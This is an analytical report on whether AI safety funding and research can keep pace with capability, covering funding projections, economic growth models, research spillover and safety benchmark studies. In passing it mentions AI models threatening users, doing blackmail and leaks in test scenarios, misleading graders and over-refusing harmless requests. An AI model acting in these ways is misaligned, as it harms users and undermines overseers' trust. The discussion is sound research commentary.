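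Manifund estimates charitable AI safety funding at $566 million for 2025 and expects $1.85 billion for 2026, an increase of 227%. Over the same period, capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was due to grow 77%, from $410 billion to $725 billion. Safety funding would therefore rise from 0.14% to 0.26% of those companies' capital expenditure, a factor of 1.85. If the ratio kept growing by that factor each year, it would reach 10% about six years after 2026.

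Nobody should read this as a forecast. After six more years of such growth, charities would be giving AI safety about $2.3 trillion a year, and the four companies would be investing $22 trillion, more than two-thirds of what the whole US economy now produces. The totals are also poor stand-ins for research, and the growth rates come from a single pair of years, one of which is partly guesswork. Small changes to the inputs move the date a long way:

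| Assumption | Ratio in 2026 | Yearly factor | Years from 2026 to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's totals, same growth every year | 0.26% | 1.85 | 6 |
| The lower 2025 total of $508 million | 0.26% | 2.06 | 5 |
| Half of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 pays for later years | 0.19% | 1.35 | 13 |
| From 2026, safety grows 30% a year and capital expenditure 20% | 0.26% | 1.08 | 46 |

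Such a projection would have failed badly for US nanotechnology. Hazard research's share of federal nanotechnology spending rose from 3.4% in 2007 to 7.4% in 2013, a factor of about 1.14 a year. At that rate, it would have reached 31% by 2024, but the actual share that year was about 2.4%.

### Work that has to happen in order

Even if the ratio of safety to capability research rises, safety research can still catch up too late, because some of it has to happen in sequence. Researchers can't test a fix for deceptive behaviour in AI models until they can detect the behaviour, and they can't improve the fix until they have seen how it fails.

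Suppose a safety problem takes five stages of research, each lasting a year and each depending on the one before. Capability doubles every year and becomes dangerous at 16 times its present level, which is four doublings away. Safety research then finishes a year late even if it starts today. It finishes in time only if

delay before starting + (number of stages × length of a stage) ≤ number of doublings × doubling time.

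Safety funding could grow faster than capability funding every year, and the last stage of the safety work could still be unfinished when the danger arrives. If safety funding triples every year while capability funding doubles, the ratio of safety to capability funding grows by half each year, from 1% now to about 5% by then.

More money helps if it can shorten the stages. Suppose a larger team could do four months of each 12-month stage almost instantly, but the other eight months are experiments that can't be sped up. Enough funding would then cut the research from five years to 40 months, and it would finish eight months before the danger arrives. Slowing capability growth also works. If capability doubled every 15 months instead of every 12, the danger would be five years away and the research would finish just in time.

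Reactor safety in the United States followed a similar course. Between 1969 and 1973, regulation's share of the Atomic Energy Commission's combined budget for regulation and civilian reactor development more than tripled, but nuclear tests of emergency cooling still began about seven years late. The delay came partly from diverted money, so it is better evidence that safety work can run late even while regulation's share rises than that the work couldn't have gone faster.

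In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) replaces the stages with a stock of safety knowledge that an AI company builds with its computing power. The scenario runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. A regulator wants to promise that the risk of losing control of AI will never exceed about 4.8% a month. The regulator also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival could then take the lead.

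Without any safety knowledge, the danger from running the final system would be about 57 times the permitted level, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The two promises together allow 30 months. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises, because even 30 months of nothing but safety research would not be enough.

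In the scenario, the company normally gives safety 5% of its computing power, which would achieve only about 2.2 of the 5.8 halvings in 18 months. Raising the share twentyfold, to 100%, speeds up learning by only a factor of 2.7, because Gan assumes that returns diminish and that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing.

The 57% is a bare minimum, since a company that did only safety research would never develop the final system. Gan therefore considers a policy that allows for both, in which the company spends a year entirely on safety and then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Because its computing power doubles every six months, the company can by then keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it puts all the rest into safety, it keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes.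 At that level, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no service until the 30 months are over.

These numbers depend on their inputs, most of which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan calls the inputs judgements, not estimates, and notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 75% full-speed risk is also far above the 5% to 10% he cites as typical in surveys of AI researchers. If that risk were 10% and the monthly limit stayed the same, the company would need only about two halvings, or roughly six months of all-out safety research. Whether safety research has time to catch up therefore depends at least as much on how dangerous the technology is as on how fast researchers work.

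### When to do safety work

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to delay safety work even if it takes years. He called the reason nearsightedness, meaning that people understand a danger better when it is closer. Someone who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safer may discover that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

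Ord thought some work is more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, and people who learn useful skills early have longer to use them. He suggested that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Money and political influence also hold their value well, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. He accepted that research with many stages that depend on earlier ones should start early too, but he was least sure of this consideration. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

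He therefore recommended spending about a decade on recruiting, training and choosing priorities, and doing more of the direct research in the decades that followed. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or win the field academic respect.

The advice depended on having plenty of time. In the survey of experts he used, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among leading AI researchers. If the danger is five years away, a recruit who needs four years of training has one year left to help.

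In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that uncertainty about when a danger will arrive makes early research more valuable, because only people working now can do anything about a danger that arrives early. If it arrives late, many others will also be able to work on it.

His argument rests on diminishing returns. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of one person's work or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra researcher-year therefore helps about ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

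Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger arrives early, after 100 researcher-years of work, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, after 1,000. An extra year of research now helps in both cases, so its value is proportional to 0.2/100 + 0.8/1,000, or 0.0028. A year of research done later helps only if the danger is late, so its value on the same scale is 0.8/1,000, or 0.0008. If both years are equally well targeted, the early one is worth 3.5 times as much. It remains the better choice unless poor targeting reduces its value by more than about 71%.

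So early work can be worth more despite being less well aimed. But if Ord was right that specific research done early might lose more than 90% of its value, waiting would still be better in this example. The disagreement is therefore about how much today's researchers know about the systems that will be dangerous. Ord added a note to his essay accepting Cotton-Barratt's point and saying the effect could be large.

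Cotton-Barratt used the same reasoning to compare safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for the inputs:

| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon, divided by probability of AI later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| How relevant present work is to AI soon, divided by its relevance to AI later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
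| Total work the later problem will receive, divided by the total for the soon problem | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done on the later problem, divided by work done on the soon problem | 3 | 1 to 10 |

If extra work today doesn't change how much others do, work on the soon problem is 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later one (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). The problem is much less likely to arrive soon, but if it does, so few people will have had time to work on it that each contribution will count for more.

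The result reverses if work attracts more work. Cotton-Barratt considered an extreme case in which a 1% increase in the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher for good. The effect of an extra year of work then depends on the percentage it adds to the current total, not on future totals. An extra year adds 10% to the total for a problem that has had ten years of work, but only about 3% for one that has had 30. With the median inputs, work on the soon problem is worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66 times as much as work on the later one, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable.

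He expected the truth to lie somewhere between. The inputs were guesses by five to eight people and varied widely. Using all the lowest guesses in the direct comparison gives 0.12 instead of 3.3, and using all the highest gives 153. The calculation helps show which facts matter, but it can't settle where the next researcher should go.

Cotton-Barratt also noticed a reason people may neglect early dangers even when preparing for them is worthwhile. If a danger has a 1% chance of arriving soon, then 99 times in 100 the people who prepared for it will look as though they wasted years.

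The historical record supports both men's views. Early American research on reactor safety concentrated on the wrong kind of leak, while early experiments on recombinant DNA addressed the right questions.

### Wealth and the value of survival

Ord and Cotton-Barratt were advising people who already wanted to reduce risk. Economists have asked whether a whole society would want more safety as it grew richer. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones studied an economy in which some technologies save lives, others threaten them, and inventors can work on safety or on ordinary products. As people get richer, each additional purchase adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. Society should then move inventors into safety and accept slower growth in consumption.

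The result holds only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people consume more. Economists measure this speed with γ (gamma). Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of its previous level if γ = 2, but only to about 71% if γ = 0.5.

If consumption is measured so that a person consuming 1 unit a year would be indifferent between living and dying, then in the standard formula with γ = 2, someone consuming 10 units values a year of life at nine times their annual consumption. Someone consuming 20 units values it at 19 times, so survival becomes steadily more important relative to consumption as people grow richer. With γ = 0.5, someone consuming 10 units values a year of life at about 1.4 times their annual consumption, and the multiple stays below 2 however rich people become. They would spend more on safety as they grew richer, but not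 a much larger share of their income.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that such models seem consistent with data and that safety therefore deserves more priority than faster growth. It also notes that in Jones's main model, growth is harmful only because it competes with safety for inventors.

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) applies similar reasoning to catastrophes that could end civilization. With moderate values for the model's inputs, the yearly risk rises and then falls, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner warned that disaster might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

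Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) later built a simpler version in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Technology lets a society consume up to *A*, but the society consumes only a fraction *x* of that and gives up the rest for safety, by spending money or banning risky products. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β. The exponent α determines how fast risk rises as technology advances, and β determines how fast it falls as the society gives up more consumption.

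In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, while halving *x* cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology but kept its consumption the same would halve *x*, and its risk would fall by half (2 × 1/4). A society can lower its risk this way, without consuming less, whenever β is larger than α.

At first, the best policy is to give up no consumption, because people are poor, each purchase matters to them, and the future they would be protecting isn't yet worth much. Meanwhile, the risk rises as fast as technology does, by 2% a year in the simulation. Eventually restraint becomes worth the lost consumption, and from then on the society gives up a growing share of what it could consume.

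Trammell and Aschenbrenner start the simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set γ at 1.5 and today's risk at 0.1% a year. In the simulation, risk peaks around the middle of this century, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from now on is about 65%. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak isn't a prediction.

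Even on this hopeful path, the risk falls in the long run by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes around 170 years to halve, while growth in consumption drops from 2% a year to 0.8%. About 3 percentage points of the 35% chance of catastrophe come before the peak, and nearly all the rest come after it. A society could therefore face most of the danger even after it has begun devoting a record share of its resources to safety.

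Several things break the result:

- If γ is 1 or less, the risk never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that put γ above 1.
- If β is no larger than α, a society can keep the danger down only by cutting its consumption towards zero.
- If safety policy doesn't respond to technology, faster progress can be fatal. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Speeding up technology alone then turns a world that might survive into one that can't.

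The policy condition looks the most doubtful for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result needs a policy that is, or eventually becomes, close to optimal. The model has a single planner who weighs consumption against survival, but the companies and governments developing AI compete. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, includes the objection that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich a society becomes, which is the same problem as in the race model.

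They also claim, more surprisingly, that faster progress can make survival more likely. If danger comes from living with a certain level of technology, as with stockpiles of nuclear weapons, moving through that level quickly leaves less time for a disaster. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The claim is weaker if the danger comes from inventing itself. In what Jones calls a "Russian roulette" model, each advance carries its own chance of disaster, so stopping altogether would be safest, and making the same advances faster leaves the total risk unchanged. Developing several risky technologies at once could also be worse than developing them one by one. Much of the worry about AI concerns new systems whose behaviour nobody yet understands, which looks more like the roulette case. In a revised version of *Existential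 Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) nonetheless argue that if any risky technology already exists, risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, and that this rate may easily be high.

The broad historical trend fits these models. Rich countries now demand safety tests for drugs and crash standards for cars that poorer generations did without. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Ord that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, up from practically nothing 300 years ago. That was still only about one dollar in every million of the world's output, though they think the estimate greatly understates the true effort because it leaves out what people forgo through regulation. Safety spending in particular fields can also fall for years while a country grows richer, as US spending on nanotechnology hazards and reactor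 safety did.

### Why a lag can last

Researchers tend to work on what earlier researchers worked on. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models this tendency in an economy that can use "dirty" inputs, such as coal, or "clean" ones, such as solar power. Inventors improve whichever technology promises more profit. If dirty technology is ahead, improving it is usually more profitable, so it moves further ahead.

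In a simplified example of how the gap grows, dirty technology has a productivity of 100 and clean technology has 50. A year of research improves either by 10%, which adds ten units to the dirty technology but only five to the clean one, so every inventor works on the dirty one. If a government pays them all to switch today, clean technology takes a little over seven years to reach 100. If the government waits five years, dirty technology will have reached 161, and clean technology will then need more than 12 years to match it.

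Acemoglu and colleagues also found that delaying the switch to clean technology prolongs the period of slow growth. But they found that the policy can be temporary if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. *Climate Change and Technology* (Acemoglu 2016) explains that firms will improve clean technology on their own once it is ahead. The Breakthrough Institute's *Without Government the Market Fails and Fails Badly* adds that a temporary policy may still have to last a long time. The best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax alone would have to be extremely high to redirect research.

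A later review by Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues reports evidence for the model's basic mechanism, finding that firms' choices between green and dirty innovation depend on their past choices. Similarly, "scientific inertia" has kept many safety researchers studying lead, mercury and DDT.

The hopeful finding may not carry over to AI safety. Research on detecting deception in AI models can't replace research on making them more capable in the way that solar power can replace coal. Customers want a product that is both capable and safe. When two things are useful mainly in combination, research tends to go to whichever is holding the product back, even without a subsidy. But this happens only if customers notice the weakness and will pay to have it fixed.

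Reinforcement learning from human feedback passed that test and spread without grants. Methods for controlling untrustworthy models haven't passed it yet, because most customers have no use for them and much of the harm they are meant to prevent would fall on other people. In that case, the research has no paying customers and no point at which it pulls ahead and supports itself.

If pressure to fund safety research is temporary, the increase in funding may be too. In nanotechnology, hazard research's share of federal spending rose after outside criticism, then fell below its 2007 level. Safety testing of new drugs has lasted much longer because the law still requires it.

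## Does safety research also advance capability?

Some safety research also advances capability. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed it partly to align AI systems, and companies then used it to make chatbots people would pay for. Work like this is both safety and capability research, so the safety share depends on how it is classified. In the classification of 55,794 conference papers from 2019 to 2026, safety made up 4.2%. About a fifth of the safety papers were on alignment training, and moving them to capability would cut the safety share to 3.4%.

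A research budget is hard to divide into safety and capability spending when the same work serves both. A team that trains a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful and also easier to sell. Accountants call the team's wages a joint cost because the same hour of work produces both results, and any split between them is only a convention. Similarly, in biodefence, scientists who study a microbe to make a vaccine may also learn what makes it dangerous.

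### Training from human feedback

To train a model this way, researchers show people pairs of its answers and ask which is better. They use thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts what people will prefer, then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. This can teach behaviour that is hard to write down as rules, such as being polite or recognising when a request is dangerous.

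Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He saw it as a first step towards aligning much more powerful systems, whose actions people might need AI's help to judge. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success, he defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano argued that researchers can't easily study the harder alignment problems until someone has solved the basic ones. Once they have a working basic method, they can look for cases where a model learns to mislead the people grading it. Many of the more ambitious proposals also need the same components as the basic methods, especially a way to learn from scarce human judgements.

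Christiano thought safety research sped up capability progress only a little, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. For example, if 5% of researchers worked on safety and each advanced capability a tenth as fast as a capability researcher, they would account for about 0.5% of capability progress. He also expected companies to adopt the method eventually, whoever developed it. His "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

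Christiano's main critic in the comments thought human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic argued that ChatGPT had advanced capability as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved and that a free, simple chat window had let the public see what AI could already do. He expected that training the model on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

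Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was 2% to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer, and the critic guessed eight to 16 weeks, but neither had a way to check.

The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was soon in the news for threatening its users. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that this omission made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But this was an outsider's guess about the training, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly.

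A second critic argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it had done harm by advancing capability. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if others would have done it later, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His point about timing is good, but it applies to the harm too, because the early work gave a head start both to safety researchers working on the next problems and to companies selling chatbots. The later boom in preprints on the method, which happened without recorded grants, fits both Christiano's claim that companies would have paid for it and his critics' claim that it was commercially valuable.

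Safety research can also lead to harm by making a product safe enough to sell. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a cleaning robot that no company could sell at a profit because it occasionally kills babies. If researchers fix that fault, the company can sell the robot, even if a rarer and larger danger remains. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a model that does exactly what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. It recommends that papers on alignment methods include a short assessment of this risk.

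### When extra safety spending still helps

A safety project can advance capability and still be worth funding. Suppose a field has done 100 units of capability research and 10 units of safety research, and a funder pays for 10 more units of safety research. If 30% of the new research also advances capability, safety rises to 20 units and capability to 103. The ratio of safety to capability improves from 10% to 19.4%.

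In this field, the ratio would get worse only if the project added more than ten times as much to capability as to safety. That could happen if the results attracted investors. If $50 million of safety research led companies to spend an extra $1 billion on capability research, 20 times as much, the ratio would fall.

But a better ratio doesn't guarantee that safety is catching up, because new capabilities create new safety problems. The table shows what the funder's 10 units achieve, depending on how much safety work each new unit of capability requires.

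| Safety work required per unit of capability | Safety work done | New safety work created | Change in unfinished safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 | 3 | Falls by 7 |
| 3 units | 10 | 9 | Falls by 1 |
| 4 units | 10 | 12 | Rises by 2 |

With a 30% spillover, the break-even point is about 3.3 units (1 ÷ 0.3). Above that, extra safety spending improves the ratio but leaves more safety work undone than before.

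The funder can improve the result by choosing projects with less spillover. With 10% spillover, the break-even point rises to 10 units. Taking the money from capability research helps even more, because capability would then lose 10 units and regain three, ending at 93 instead of 103. If capability researchers would have made the same discovery a year later, the spillover only brings those three units forward by a year.

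The example assumes that all of the work is useful to safety. If 30% of the budget instead pays for capability research labeled as safety, the funder gets only seven units of safety for every ten it buys, and the break-even point falls to about 2.3. The field's published safety share would also be too high at the start, at 9.1% (10 out of 110) instead of 6.4% (7 out of 110).

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) derives a similar limit for a fund that pays for alignment research. In its model, the fund can tolerate less spillover when more safety work remains, and more when dangerous systems are further from release. These models show what a funder needs to know, but nobody has good measurements of the spillover from real projects.

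### The Safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated the related question of whether common safety tests measure anything other than general capability. For their main results, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, language, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests and gave each model a single capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

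Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models on each safety test and calculated how closely that ranking matched their capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The team treated anything below 40% as low. Pairs of capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlated with capability at a similar level was hardly distinct from a capability test.

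| What a higher score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
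| Resists tricks people wrote to get harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability. A company could therefore build a larger model, report better scores on those tests and claim progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", even if it is unintentional. They add that people tend to label work as safety research if a safety team or a famous safety researcher did it, and that scientists have a reason to use the label when they apply for grants. Both can inflate estimates of safety's share of research when those estimates rely on labels.

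Small choices in scoring can change the result. The Brier score, another common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the measure in the table. The correlation is higher because the Brier score also rewards a model for getting more answers right.

The study is good evidence that some safety scores rise with general capability, but it doesn't measure how much safety research advances capability. The more capable models may have scored well partly because their developers gave them more safety training. To measure spillover directly, researchers would need to apply a safety technique to a model and compare its capability before and after.

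### What later studies found

Work since 2025 supports Ren and colleagues' advice to check each test separately, but some correlations look different in newer models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two knowledge exams. Models that scored higher on the exams tended to be better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60, on a scale from −1 to +1) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Exam scores had almost no correlation with resistance to tricks meant to get harmful answers (+0.08).

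When Wang and colleagues expanded the group to about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and +0.34. Developers may have improved their safeguards since 2024, when the more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting such tricks, but the ranges of uncertainty are too wide to be sure. The team also found that two safety scores appeared to trade off against each other in seven models (−0.64), but the pattern vanished in 18 (+0.02). Small groups can therefore be misleading, and Ren and colleagues had only 26 chat models, so their moderate correlations are less reliable than their extreme ones.

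The correlation with capability again depended on the scoring rule. One of Wang and colleagues' tests asks models to spot dangerous behaviour in records of what AI agents did. Its main score correlated strongly with scores on one of the knowledge exams (+0.76), but the ability to recognise harmless records barely did (+0.16). A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

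Safety may be several traits rather than a single quality that rises or falls with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of up to 192 models on eight safety tests and found three underlying traits: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a higher score on one safety test could mean a lower score on another.

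Other studies have found that more capable models don't reliably behave more safely. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how likely models are to take unsafe actions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most likely to act unsafely. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but much less likely to do so. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, compared newer and older models from the same companies. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

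### When capability research improves safety

Capability research can reduce harm too. A model that interprets its instructions correctly makes fewer mistakes, and one that finds flaws in software can help defenders as well as attackers. Ren and colleagues conclude that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in the wrong hands. Consistent with this, the more capable models in their study had better safety scores on misconceptions but worse ones on weapons knowledge.

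A weak model can also look safer than it is. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents that operate phones in 700 risky moments, such as a payment screen. AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action about 90% of the time but took the safe one, such as asking the user first, only 19% of the time. In most of the other cases, it tapped the wrong place or did nothing useful. If its developers made it better at using a phone without improving its judgement, it could become more dangerous.

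In Tang and colleagues' tests, skill at ordinary phone tasks didn't determine how safely a model acted. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 both succeeded at about 53% of those tasks, but at risky moments Claude took the safe action in 58% of cases and MobileAgent in 16%.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that unsolved alignment problems may slow capability research, because companies can't make good use of systems they can't control. If so, companies have a commercial reason to pay for some alignment research, and solving those problems would allow capability research to move faster.

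Some researchers also want to speed up the particular capabilities that would let AI do alignment research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues against making this a priority. People can hand alignment research to AI only if the AI is both skilled and trustworthy, and general progress is more likely to bring skill than trustworthiness.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

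Some people argue that safety researchers need the most capable models because some dangerous behaviour may not appear in weaker ones. Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen once systems were much closer to posing a serious risk. On this view, a company that builds more powerful models also gives safety researchers something to study.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) answers with a simple model in which a developer is safe only while it knows how to handle systems more capable than the one it has built. Racing makes the developer's systems more capable and leaves less time to learn how to handle them. If companies replace their models every six months instead of every 12, researchers have half as long to study each generation or use it in their work.

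The paper adds that much safety research checks how dangerous a model is, and the results are much less useful if the developer isn't in a position to hold back after a bad result. The need for realistic models is a good reason to give safety researchers early access to them, but a weaker reason to build the next one sooner, since researchers still have plenty to learn from current models.

### Differential technology development

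Even if safety and capability research can't be fully separated, a funder can still try to change the order in which discoveries arrive. This approach, called differential technology development, means deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds an early version among the Mohists, a school of thought in ancient China, who spread knowledge of how to defend cities in the hope of making wars of conquest impractical.

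The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the modern principle of differential technological development in 2002 and made it better known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wanted to slow technologies that threaten humanity's survival and speed up those that protect people from nature or other technologies. He thought people would probably develop most important technologies eventually, so the order in which they did so mattered especially. For instance, it would be better to learn how to control very powerful AI before building it.

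In *Differential technology development* (2022), which advises governments, charities and companies, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues pointed out that policymakers usually try to shape one technology at a time, though one technology can reduce the risks of another or serve as a less risky replacement. Governments already use this idea when they favour low-emission technologies over those that burn fossil fuels.

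Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wanted to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He put more weight than Bostrom on speeding up protection and on preventing governments or companies from gaining too much power in the name of safety.

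Critics object that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will be protective. Christiano saw human feedback as alignment research in 2017, but it also helped to sell chatbots. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments poorly predicted which safety tests would be independent of capability. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* points out that some discoveries are needed for both good and bad technologies. Delaying those discoveries would delay the protective technologies too.

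Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the approach depends on anticipating or recognising a technology's effects and on being able to change its timing, but they argue that both are sometimes possible. They think the approach can still work after a harmful technology has begun to spread, so funders don't always have to predict its effects early. For example, governments began subsidising low-emission energy on a large scale after the harm from fossil fuels was well known. This argument is weaker for a technology that could cause a catastrophe soon after its first use.

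Funders could also measure spillover as they go. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* describes a fund that would pay only for projects whose results correlate weakly enough with capability, using Ren and colleagues' method. A low correlation wouldn't rule out spillover, though, because a technique that hardly changes a model's capability score could still make the model easier to sell. The fund could also measure the correlation only after results came in. If researchers had already published a method as useful as human feedback by then, cutting off their grants wouldn't stop companies from using it.

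## How much should be spent on safety, and could the money be used well?

Proposals for safety spending range from about 5% of what developers spend on research to more than 15% of a country's income. The highest figures come from an economic model whose most important inputs are guesses, and the lower ones are rules of thumb. Even the lowest proposal would exceed what charities expect to give AI safety in 2026. But the field has only about 600 specialist technical researchers and a few dozen people choosing grants, so it would struggle to use a sudden increase in funding well unless AI systems could do much of the research.

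### What survival is worth

Charles Jones used an earlier growth model to ask whether richer societies would choose more safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he turned to AI. He assumed that companies will develop advanced AI whatever happens, that it poses a one-time risk of killing everyone about ten years from now, and that people care only about their own survival.

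US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by staying at home.

His quick estimate multiplies three numbers:

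spending on safety ÷ remaining consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01, meaning that a 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of life at 180 years of average consumption ($10 million ÷ $56,000). Multiplying the three (0.01 × 0.01 × 180) gives 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly that share of its GDP.

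The full model gives a much larger figure. In its main case, spending can remove only half of the 1% risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP in total. The removable risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.17% (0.5% × 0.5^1.58), and the total risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
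|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

Jones's model multiplies the value of life, the risk, and the share of the risk that money can remove, so halving any one of them has the same effect. Jones considers values of life from $5 million to $15 million, a threefold range. Estimates of the risk vary far more widely, and nobody has measured how much of it money could remove. The amount of removable risk is therefore the assumption that matters most. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

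### A problem with the units

The March 2025 version of Jones's model seems to mix two units of time. It measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats the ten years as a single period, so giving up a share of ten years' income counts as giving up the same share of one year's.

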